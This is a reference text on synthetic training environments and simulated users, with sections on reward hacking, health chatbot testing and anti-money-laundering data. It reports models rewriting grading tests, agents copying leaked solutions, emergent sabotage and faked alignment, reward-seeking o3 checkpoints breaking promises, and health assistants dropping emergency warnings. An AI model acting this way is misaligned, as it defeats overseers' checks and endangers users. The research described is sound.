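Wu and colleagues compared Envs-FORGE with three simpler ways of generating tasks, using 100 finished environments from each. On one version of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, a Qwen 3.5 model scored 40.0% before training, 46.8% after training with the best simpler method and 49.2% after training with Envs-FORGE. On two other benchmarks, Envs-FORGE beat the best simpler method by 2.1 and 1.3 points. These margins are small, and they did not test Envs-FORGE with its difficulty selection switched off, so the results don't isolate the effect of that selection.

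The difficulty of training problems affects whether models cheat as well as how efficiently they learn. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests that graded them. At first, both models tried to cheat but failed, because they wrote new tests that their own programs couldn't pass. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After about 25 training steps, they returned to cheating and succeeded by replacing the tests with a line of code that only printed a message.

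When the problems were easier, one of the two models kept solving them honestly and never went back to cheating. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count at each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. The experiment used small models and an unusually open loophole, but it suggests that a model is more likely to find ways to cheat when it has little chance of earning reward honestly.

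### Testing the scoring rule

Developers harden an environment by attacking it themselves before a model trains in it. Xiaomi's procedure for MiMo-V2.6, a well-documented example, mostly concerns programming tasks in which an agent must fix a bug in existing software.

Xiaomi first runs the tests with and without a known correct solution. The tests for the bug must fail before the fix and pass after it, with the same results in eight reruns. The reruns catch the worst of the tests that give different results on identical code, but a test that wrongly fails 10% of the time still has a 43% chance of passing all eight (0.9^8).

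Developers need to test a scoring rule on wrong solutions as well as correct ones, because a correct solution shows only that the rule can accept good work. For office tasks, such as preparing a report from a company's files, Xiaomi writes solutions that look finished but don't do the job. Xiaomi also checks for unwanted changes to unrelated files and records. The pharmacy could use the same check to catch an agent that moves the right prescription but deletes another customer's.

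A scoring rule can both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. In one group of security tasks, the agent has to produce an input that triggers a particular bug. An existing benchmark accepts any input that crashes the faulty version of a program but not the repaired one. This rule rejects correct answers if the repair was incomplete, and it may accept wrong ones if the two versions differ by more than the repair. Xiaomi instead requires the crash to be of the right type and in the right place.

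It also uses a second agent, the auditor, to check the rewards. After the first agent attempts each task four times, the auditor reads the attempts and the tests, decides what a correct solution requires, and compares its own judgement of each attempt with the reward. A rewarded attempt that looks wrong suggests that the tests are too lax, while an unrewarded attempt that looks right suggests that they are too strict or that something broke.

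Four attempts reveal only fairly common problems. If 10% of attempts contain an error that the tests miss, the auditor has a 34% chance of seeing at least one. A single training group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of containing such an error, and when it does, the model will learn from it.

### Searching for exploits

Some of Xiaomi's agents earned their reward by looking up the answer. One had to fix a bug in an old version of pytest, a tool for testing Python code. It installed a newer version and read how the developers had fixed the bug. Another found the fix in the public discussion of the bug report. Xiaomi responded by cutting off internet access and deleting later versions of the code, along with any logs or temporary files that might contain the solution.

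A specialised "hack agent", guided by examples of earlier cheating, then looked for remaining loopholes. It found many that Xiaomi had not seen in training. Xiaomi ran the agent again after each round of repairs, and it repeatedly found more, until it could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

This is a sensible place to stop, but it doesn't prove that the environments are secure. The model in training changes with every step and may become better at finding loopholes than the hack agent was. Xiaomi therefore also audited attempts throughout training and set an attempt's reward to zero when its grading model confirmed that the attempt had used a leaked solution. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts. With about 25,000 attempts per step, that could still mean several hundred each step, and it doesn't include any cheating the grader missed.

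Training with tests can also teach a model bad habits that fall short of cheating. Xiaomi trained one version of its smaller model with tests alone and another with a grader that also compared the quality of successful solutions. The version trained with tests alone increasingly hid error messages, relaxed safety checks in the code and changed settings to suit the tests. These changes may help a program pass the tests, but they make it less safe to use.

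A model can exploit the reward rule even when the software has no bugs. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models, much as the auditor in Petri does. When the reward depended on how worrying the findings were, the model learned to manufacture alarming ones. When they instead rewarded it for identifying a bad behaviour they had planted in the target, it learned to announce conclusions it had not established.

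Rosu and Wang solved most of the problem by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target and reward the better one. They also made half the training targets harmless. The trained model then matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 overall and almost never raised a false alarm.

The last step is to decide whether to repair an environment or drop it. A generated environment costs less than a dollar, so dropping a faulty one is usually cheaper than having a person repair it. But if developers always drop the environments that are hard to grade, the model will train mostly on tasks with clear answers. Environments that cover a rare or dangerous situation are worth repairing.

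### Adding failures, conflicts and difficult users

Generated environments mostly work smoothly unless developers make them fail. Wu and colleagues mention two systems for command-line tasks that deliberately introduce failures. CLI-Gym breaks working software so that the agent has something to repair, and TermiGen inserts errors into the agent's sequence of actions.

Developers could make the pharmacy environment harder in three ways. Its stock tool could time out or return yesterday's figures. The instructions could conflict, for example if a customer asks for an early refill that the shop's rules forbid. The simulated customer could be confused, angry or trying to obtain someone else's medicine, although simulated users can be unlike real people, as an earlier section showed.

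Each addition needs a matching change to the scoring rule. If the stock tool is broken and the agent is rewarded only for completing the order, it can earn that reward only by pretending that the medicine is in stock. Wu and Tang's results suggest that this is likely to teach the agent to cheat. The agent should get full reward for telling the customer that it can't check the stock. The pharmacy also needs similar cases in which the tool works. Otherwise, the agent may learn to report a fault whenever it is unsure, just as an auditor trained without harmless targets learns to raise false alarms.

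The most encouraging evidence that training on difficult situations improves a model's behaviour outside training comes from OpenAI. The company wrote realistic scenarios in health, law, engineering and other fields that test traits such as truthfulness under pressure, ambiguity or competing incentives. After it added a small number of them to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning, the model improved on dozens of other tests, including those for deception, reward hacking and harmful advice.

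Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with openly available models and data because OpenAI had not published the details of its own. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they reproduced the main results, including better behaviour in fields the training had not covered. The effect was much weaker in two other models. They suspect that their synthetic scenarios were not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models have less room to improve. If the first explanation is right, the quality of the scenarios matters more than how easily a team can generate them.

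Xiaomi tested a milder kind of variation. It trained a model with four different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, and tested it with three others. The average success rate with the unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66%. This shows that the model's skills carried over to new harnesses, but it doesn't show whether the model would cope with broken tools or conflicting instructions.

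### How flawed environments affect wider behaviour

A model that learns to cheat in one environment may start to misbehave elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in programming environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, attempt sabotage and pretend to share its developers' aims.

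Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three remedies helped: preventing the model from cheating in the training environment, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that environment. With the last method, called inoculation prompting, the model isn't disobeying anyone when it cheats, so it is less likely to learn that disobedience is rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) caution in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that inoculation prompting is only a partial remedy and that the model can still generalise in undesirable ways.

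MacDiarmid and colleagues chose environments that were open to cheating. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also studied deliberate loopholes. It trained models in four flawed environments, and they often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. Most ordinary training environments presumably have no serious flaw, but training in them may still teach a model to optimize for its grader.

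This tendency is called reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, which depends only on what the model does. A reward-seeking model thinks about what will earn a high reward and acts accordingly. It may still behave well, for example by deciding not to fake a test result because a grader would probably notice. Xiaomi's penalty for confirmed cheating could produce either honest models or reward-seeking ones, and their training scores would look the same.

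Højmark and colleagues found a way to tell whether a model is following what its developers want or what the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, some about what OpenAI's leaders wanted and others about what the grader rewarded. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task. A model that follows only its developers' wishes should choose what it believes they want, even when it believes the grader rewards the opposite.

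The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest when it expected honesty to be rewarded and dishonest when it expected finishing the task to be rewarded. The researchers found a similar but less uniform trend in 14 programming tests on harmless questions of style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between users and the company's leaders and didn't mention the grader, the model's preferences changed little during training.

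They also measured a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned during training to cheat on tests. The grader's supposed preferences shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Exploitable environments may therefore increase reward-seeking as well as cheating.

The trend may not be universal. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Both results could be right, since o3 and Olmo 3 were trained differently. The o3 versions were also unfinished, so the 87% figure is weak evidence of how often the released o3 would break a promise.

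### Whether more variety is safer

Agent World Model's results show that training in too few environments makes a model worse at its job. More variety should also make a model safer by discouraging bad habits that work only in a particular environment. Variety by itself doesn't discourage a model from paying attention to the grader, because that works in every environment.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, uses a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during training. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training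 if the training was varied enough.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model has a separate good habit for each environment, and each habit starts out 1,000 times as strong as reward-seeking. Every training step doubles the strength of whatever earned the reward. A habit grows only when the model trains in its own environment, while reward-seeking grows at every step. The table shows the result of 20 steps, divided equally among the environments:

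| Environments | Growth of each good habit | Growth of reward-seeking | Good habit compared with reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,000,000 times | about 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 1 |
| 2 | about 1,000 times | about 1,000,000 times | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 4 times | about 1,000,000 times | 1 to 260 |

The example leaves out that good behaviour can also be general. A tendency to do what the user asked would earn rewards in every sound environment and grow as fast as reward-seeking. Reward-seeking would then grow faster only in flawed environments, where the grader rewards something else. If 2% of steps were like this, reward-seeking would catch up after about 500 steps, or about 5,000 if only 0.2% were. Real training is far messier, but the calculation explains why removing flaws solves the problem and adding more environments with the same share of flaws doesn't.

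Even flawless environments would not eliminate reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly guesses the grading criteria earns the same reward as one whose goal is to help, so training cannot favour the helpful one. More varied training doesn't change this unless the new environments reward the two differently.

Varied safety training helped in Anthropic's experiment, and OpenAI's scenarios improved behaviour well outside the fields they covered. In both cases, the researchers chose the additional material for the behaviour it rewarded. Developers adding environments should therefore consider what behaviour the new ones will reward that the existing ones do not. A thousand more online shops will probably make the agent better at using shops, but a few dozen environments that reward it for admitting mistakes may do more for safety.

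### What people contribute

In Agent World Model, GPT-5 wrote the tasks, software and checks and also judged the results, so gaps in its knowledge could affect every part. For example, if the software and checks wrongly allowed a pharmacy to transfer any prescription to another branch, the software would still run and a reference solution would still earn full reward. A pharmacist who knows that special rules apply to some controlled drugs would spot the error.

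Experts are most useful at the start and when the reward and the auditor disagree. At the start, they can write a few example tasks and a rubric listing what a good result must include and avoid. Language models can then produce variations. If the pharmacy had 1,000 tasks with four attempts each, and the reward and the auditor disagreed on 5% of attempts, pharmacists would have 200 cases to review. They should also read a random sample of the rest, because the reward and the auditor can agree and both be wrong.

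Real work is a good source of tasks. Xiaomi collected programming requests from its own employees and used real documents to build its office environments. Its security tasks come from a public collection of tens of thousands of software bugs that people have confirmed. The pharmacy could start with the jobs its staff find most troublesome, with customers' details removed. These would probably include half-finished orders and contradictory notes that a model asked to imagine a pharmacy would leave out.

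People should also write some tasks for the final test that the agent never trains on. Generated tasks alone aren't enough, because the agent may have learned the generator's habits along with the job. If the agent's success rate rises on generated tasks but not on the pharmacists' tasks, the training has stopped being useful. If the agent finishes more of the pharmacists' tasks but also makes more unauthorised changes, the scoring rule probably needs repair.

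Neither Wang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues compared their environments with expert-built ones at equal cost. They compared synthetic methods with each other, using the same number of environments for each. At Agent World Model's prices, $10,000 buys about 17,500 synthetic environments. If an expert charged $500 to build and check one, the same money would buy 20, which may be too few to train on, given how badly the model did with 10.

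A more useful experiment would give two teams the same budget. One would spend all of it on generated environments, while the other would generate fewer and pay experts to write the original tasks and settle disputed rewards. Both teams would then train the same model for the same number of steps and test it on tasks written by other experts, counting harmful actions as well as successes.

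## Testing health systems

Researchers have run the same medical scenarios with chatbots alone, with simulated patients and with people. The three gave very different results.

Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having a medical problem and decide what to do (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

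The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
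| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, because users often left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. Only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. Many users also ignored correct suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those in users' final answers, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones.

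### What the simulated patients missed

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model that received the same scenarios and consulted the same chatbots. The 300 simulated conversations revealed part of the problem, as accuracy in identifying conditions fell from 94.9% to 60.7%, more than half of the drop seen with people.

Simulated patients were much less useful for identifying difficult scenarios. When they did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than another at choosing a course of action, people did only 2 to 3 points better on average, depending on the chatbot. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated patients' results and people's.

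The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. Bean and colleagues ran each of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario ten times. In 26 of them, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. If each had an independent 44% chance of being right, all ten would be right or all ten wrong only about once in 300 times. The researchers therefore learned little more from running the same simulated patient ten times than they would have from running it once.

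The human results have limits too. The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache may describe it better than someone who has read about it. The experiment ran between August and October 2024, so the chatbots were old by the time of publication, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer models.

The closest thing to a follow-up is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked follow-up questions and were on average 27.6% more accurate, judging by whether their top five diagnoses included the one the user reported getting from a clinician.

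By asking questions, chatbots can apparently recover some of the information people leave out. But Breda and colleagues measured the chatbot's conclusions, not whether users understood or followed them, which is where people in the Oxford study lost the most. Only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, so the accuracy figures are also weak evidence about people who never saw a doctor.

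### Why simulated patients are so alike

*The Average Patient* (2026) compares 17 models with real respondents on questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Answers range from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). People can reach the same total in very different ways, so the study compares respondents whose totals match. These four invented respondents all have a total of 12:

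| | Answers to the nine questions |
|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Person 2 | 0, 1, 3, 0, 2, 3, 3, 0, 0 |
| Simulated patient 1 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 |
| Simulated patient 2 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2 |

The two people's answers differ by a total of 14 points when compared question by question, and the simulated patients' answers differ by 6. In the study, real respondents differed from one another 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients with the same total, depending on the model and the questionnaire. People with high PHQ-9 totals answered "not at all" to 10% to 15% of the questions, while no model's simulated patients with high totals did so more than 4.5% of the time.

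The study explains this with an information budget. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so 2 bits can distinguish four possibilities and 3 bits can distinguish eight. Simulated patients can differ for only two reasons: the tester told them different things, or the model happened to answer the same question differently. The variety of their answers therefore has an upper limit:

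variety of answers ≤ information in the description + randomness of the answers

A description that names one of four severities, from mild to severe, supplies at most 2 bits of information. Chance adds little, because the models' answers were very predictable. A single PHQ-9 answer contained 0.29 to 0.73 bits of randomness on average, depending on the model, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits for people with the same totals. For the most predictable model, nine answers contain at most 9 × 0.29, or 2.6 bits, equivalent to about six equally likely sets of answers. Across four severities, that makes about 24 sets, so a tester who asks this model for 1,000 patients gets little more variety than from 24. For people, the nine answers alone allow for at least 1,300 sets.

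Longer descriptions raise the limit, but models don't necessarily use the extra information. A published collection of 400 client descriptions could supply up to 8.6 bits, enough for every client to answer differently. Yet only 43% to 68% of the models' sets of answers were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for people. Models seem to answer as a typical patient with every common symptom to a middling degree. This also makes them overstate how ill the patient is. When the description said "moderately depressed", the median total score was 17, although the moderate range ends at 14.

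The main problem for testers is that simulated patients given only a severity label have nearly every symptom. A tool that assesses patients should notice which symptoms are absent, since two people with equally severe depression may need different help. The researchers counted eight symptoms, leaving out suicidal thoughts, and found that at most 0.3% were absent in simulated interviews with these patients. A useless tool that reported every symptom as present would therefore look almost perfect.

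The best remedy was to give the model a real person's answers from a US health survey as private background for the interview. This restored half to two thirds of the variation in the original answers. The simulated patients now lacked 18.8% of the symptoms, so a useless tool that marked every symptom as present would be right 81% of the time, while the tool in the study was right 96% to 98% of the time. Some exaggeration remained. When a symptom had been present on only "several days", human raters who read the interviews usually judged it to be more frequent than that.

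Profiles generated by a statistical model of the survey data also made the interviews more varied, which helps teams that can't use real answers. But the statistical model doesn't reproduce how some symptoms tend to occur together.

### Scoring how simulated patients talk

A simulated patient can have a realistic set of symptoms and still not talk like a patient. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated depressed patients with human speakers on five features, each scored from 0 to 100: how the patient's story develops, the balance of positive and negative feeling, the variety of vocabulary, the length of messages, and the use of words associated with depression.

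For example, people wrote an average of 18 words per message, so a simulator that averages 64 gets 100 × 18/64, or 28 points, for message length. The benchmark averages this with a similar score for sentence length. Hoang and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and simulation method, of which the best averaged 64 words per message and the worst 319.

The simulated patients also got better too fast. Most stopped dwelling on their problems after about three turns and soon sounded positive. More than 40% of the human speakers were still describing their problems throughout the first 16 turns. A therapy chatbot tested on such simulated patients would look more effective than it is, because they seem to improve no matter what it says.

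The highest overall score was 61.8, for a small Llama model, and larger models were not reliably better. In 92% of comparisons, mental health professionals agreed with the benchmark about which of two simulators was more realistic. Hoang and colleagues used only pairs at least four places apart in the ranking, so the benchmark is better at separating good simulators from bad ones than at choosing between two similar ones.

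The human conversations came from actors and crowdworkers because real therapy sessions are private, so a high score shows that a simulator resembles people in a staged conversation. This may matter less than it seems to, because people with no training were much better than the models at imitating one aspect of a patient. *The Average Patient* includes data from students who faked the psychological effects of an injury. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores, while no model's ratio exceeded 0.37. However, there were only 39 fakers, and they filled in a questionnaire instead of talking.

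### Failures in three deployed chatbots

Simulated patients can expose a dangerous fault even if they aren't typical. *SIM-UT* tested three assistants on WhatsApp: one in South Africa that helps teachers and parents recognise hearing problems, one in Kenya that coaches women with diabetes, and one in India that decides who can safely join a lung rehabilitation programme. Two of the six researchers work for UserTrace, the company that developed the method.

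The local teams that run the assistants read samples of earlier conversations to check how the simulated users wrote and what limited their choices. They sent the simulated conversations back for revision until the conversations seemed representative. One simulated user in Kenya can't afford the brown rice and oats that the assistant keeps recommending, and says so in a mixture of Swahili and English. Others in India know their medicines only by colour and shape. The researchers also had to tell the simulated users to resist advice, because simulated users are too cooperative by default.

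In more than 5,000 turns of conversation, the most serious failure was that the assistants withdrew emergency warnings when users played down their symptoms without adding new facts. The assistants had usually recognised the emergency at first. One user, 32 weeks pregnant, reported that her baby was moving less. When she said that she had felt a couple of movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot, the assistant told her this could be normal. Before the repairs, the Kenyan assistant kept its warning in only two of nine such scenarios.

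Single-message tests would have missed this because the first answer was often right. User ratings probably would have too, because a frightened person may be grateful for reassurance.

Some faults lay in the software around the model, so testing the model alone could not have revealed them. The Kenyan system could end a conversation when a user said "thanks", even if an emergency was unresolved. After referring one user to a clinician, it returned her to the main menu. Her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, went to the menu instead of the assistant or a person.

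After several rounds of repairs, the Kenyan assistant kept to its warning in every scenario where the user played down a symptom. The South African assistant was only partly repaired. When a child might have meningitis, it no longer agreed that waiting until morning was fine, but it never recommended anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon.

The improvement scores are weaker evidence than the failures because the teams added scenarios between rounds and repaired the assistants using failures from the same tests. In Kenya, an error in the first three rounds also carried information about one simulated user into the next user's conversation, so the assistant addressed a farmer as a new mother. New scenarios not used for repairs would give a fairer result.

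### Physicians' checklists

Many health tests use generated conversations and rely on physicians to define a good answer. The best-known is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations, many of them written by a model. A group of 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging the next reply in each conversation and assigned points to each criterion. A judge model decides which criteria the reply meets.

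Checklists use physicians' time well, because physicians write each one once and testers can apply it to any number of models. But a total score can hide the most important failure. For example, the checklist for a conversation about chest pain might have a 10-point criterion for telling the user to call an ambulance and five 4-point criteria for things like clear language. A reply that doesn't tell the user to call an ambulance but meets the other five criteria would still score 20 out of 30, or 67%. Testers should therefore report the most important criteria separately.

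HealthBench also grades only one reply per conversation, so it can't show whether a chatbot would back down later, as the assistants in *SIM-UT* did.

### A disputed stress test

OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health, its consumer health tool, alongside HealthBench. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) then tested the tool independently in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and made 16 versions of each by changing details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

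The 51.6% failure rate for emergencies mentioned at the start of this reference comes from this study. It is based on 64 answers about only four cases, each involving either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In another test, covering strokes and three other textbook emergencies, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 answers.

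Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic version of each case to six other models. They changed the wording and the form of the answer separately. The table shows how often the models rated the four emergencies as less urgent than D:

| | Answer with a letter | Answer freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
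| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

The free answers were less dangerous than their 50% failure rate implies. All the failures were recommendations to see someone the same day, which the judges had to count as C (within 24 to 48 hours) because the scale had no closer option. Many also included advice to check blood sugar and go to the emergency department if it was high. A doctor who reviewed two of these answers considered both safe.

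Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the 51.6% figure is not a stable measure of how models handle emergencies. Their evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health handles emergencies well, because they could not test it. The format also doesn't explain all the results, since the models mostly chose a less urgent option in every format when the asthma case included no measurements. The reviewing doctor doubted that D was the only defensible answer, so part of the dispute is about medicine.

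Another result from Ramaswamy and colleagues is harder to dismiss. In one test case, a patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis message in all 16 versions of the case without laboratory results and in none of the 16 versions with normal results, even though normal results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. The answer format was the same in every version, so it can't explain the difference.

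Newer models still miss some emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 answers to high-risk questions about breathing problems, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. With so few answers, ChatGPT-5.5's failure rate on such questions could be from about 2% to 19%.

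Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting the chatbot ask questions and giving it prewritten answers. This would allow a real exchange without a simulated patient, but those answers would have to cover whatever the chatbot might ask.

### From simulation to supervised use

In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration published guidance on assessing the credibility of computer models used in applications for medical devices. Manufacturers need stronger evidence that a model is credible if a decision depends heavily on it or if a wrong decision could do serious harm. The guidance covers models based on physics or known biological mechanisms, such as a simulation of blood flowing through a heart valve. It excludes machine learning, so it sets no standard for judging whether a simulated patient is credible.

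Unrealistic simulated patients pose little risk when a team uses them to find faults, because it can check each fault directly. The risk is much greater when the team uses them to justify a release. Bean and colleagues want regulators to consider basing pre-release evaluations of health chatbots on tests with human users. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety checks like those for medical devices.

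Suppose the pharmacy chain wants its chatbot to tell customers whether they need a doctor. It could begin with simulated patients based on real symptom profiles and on the way its customers write. Some should leave out important facts, and others should play down their symptoms. These tests can reveal particular ways the chatbot fails and show whether a fix works on new cases.

The chain could then give volunteers written scenarios, as Bean and colleagues did, and have one group use the chatbot and a control group use internet search. This would test whether people can get the right advice from the chatbot and recognise it, without putting anyone at risk. The chain would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct decisions from 44% to 54%. The test wouldn't show how customers behave when they are in pain or worried about the cost of a doctor.

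The next step is to test the system with real patients while a clinician watches. Google used simulated patients to refine AMIE and actors to test it before the Boston study with 100 patients. Brodeur and colleagues gave the supervising physicians four reasons to stop a conversation: a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress, potentially harmful advice, or a request from the patient. After the conversation, the physician corrected any errors before the patient left the call.

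No stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the pharmacy would need about 3,000 supervised conversations without a stop. It would also have to gradually admit the kinds of higher-risk patients that the Boston study excluded.

An improvement in simulation may also be hard to confirm in people. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, developed a psychiatric interviewing system that identified the exact diagnosis in 60.5% of 81 simulated cases, compared with 51.9% for a simpler system. They then tested both systems with 101 volunteers and showed the diagnostic reports only to experts. The new system agreed with the experts about whether to suggest a diagnosis in 79.6% of cases, compared with 65.4% for the simpler one. The new system did better again, but with about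 50 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The last stage is a limited release in which the pharmacy follows what happens to its customers. Few studies have done this. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four eligible studies, all of tools that follow fixed rules. Chat records alone are not enough. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 sessions with a public symptom checker, but the records show what users said they intended to do afterwards, not whether they did it.

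The pharmacy could introduce the chatbot in a random half of its branches and, with customers' consent, compare how many people in each half needed emergency care after a delay. It should also repeat the simulated tests whenever the underlying model changes, because a fix for the old model may not work with the new one.

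## Testing financial systems

Finance researchers took up synthetic data early. PaySim, a simulator of mobile phone payments for fraud research, dates from 2016, and simulators of money laundering (making criminal money look legitimate) soon followed. Researchers needed them because banks rarely share real records. Transactions can reveal a customer's religion, politics or sexuality, and people have repeatedly re-identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data.

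Real records also have poor labels. Card fraud victims check their statements and complain, but launderers don't report their own crimes. Europol estimates that countries intercept less than 2% of illicit money. Even when a bank catches a suspicious case, it may never learn whether a crime took place. *Self-Organising Map Based Framework for Investigating Accounts Suspected of Money Laundering* used three years of real transactions from DNB, Norway's largest financial group. Its "suspicious" label meant that the bank's staff had investigated the case thoroughly, not that anyone had confirmed a crime.

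### Simulated economies

One way to make artificial transactions is to simulate an economy that includes criminals. An early example is BankSim, which used summary data from a Spanish bank. According to *Follow the Trail*, it produced 594,643 payments, of which 7,200 (1.2%) were fraudulent.

AMLworld, a much larger simulator from IBM, covers money laundering across many banks and currencies. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Simulated people and companies pay salaries, buy supplies and collect pensions. Some of them also earn money from nine kinds of crime, such as smuggling and extortion. They hide this money by moving it between accounts they control, often in one of eight standard patterns. In a scatter-gather pattern, for example, one account pays several others, which all pay the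 same final account. The criminals then spend the money.

The simulator tracks illicit money from one payment to the next. If a smuggler pays an associate $100 and the associate passes on $50, it labels both payments as laundering. The largest public data sets contain 175 to 180 million transactions each. About one transaction in 807 is laundering in the sets with more crime, and one in 1,750 in the others.

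Altman and colleagues checked the simulator against US payment statistics and a study of a large Italian bank. For two of the patterns, AMLworld has one laundering transaction in 21,440, and they estimate about one in 21,000 for the Italian bank. This match is weaker than it looks because it depends on the number of transactions per pattern. The Italian study counted 855 patterns with fewer than 20 accounts each, and the figure of one in 21,000 implies an average of about ten transactions per pattern. If the true average were 20, laundering would be twice as common in the Italian data.

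They did not test whether a detector trained on AMLworld works at a real bank, but they did move detectors between their own data sets. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged transactions that are laundering (precision, *P*) with the share of laundering that the detector flags (recall, *R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Three detectors trained on the small set with more laundering scored almost 0% on the small set with less. On the medium-sized sets, the same kinds of detector scored between 30% and 37% in the same test, better than detectors trained only on the set with less laundering. A detector can therefore fail completely in a slightly different version of the same simulated world, so good results in simulation don't guarantee that it will work in the real world.

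### Data fitted to a bank's records

The alternative is to fit a statistical model to real records and draw new ones from it. *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods* (Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2023) did this with 20,000 alerts from Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. Each alert came with up to a year of the client's transactions and a label showing whether the bank reported the case to the authorities or dismissed it.

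For each alert, their software summarised the client's transactions as a set of distributions, such as the typical size and timing of payments. It then learned how these summaries varied together and with the alert's outcome. To create a synthetic alert, it drew a new outcome and a matching summary, then drew individual transactions from that summary. The resulting dataset, SynthAML, has 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions. About 17% of the alerts are labelled as reported.

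Real customers often choose round amounts, such as cash withdrawals of 200 or 500 kroner, but the synthetic data spreads amounts more smoothly. It also omits counterparties, so a detector can't follow money from one account to another.

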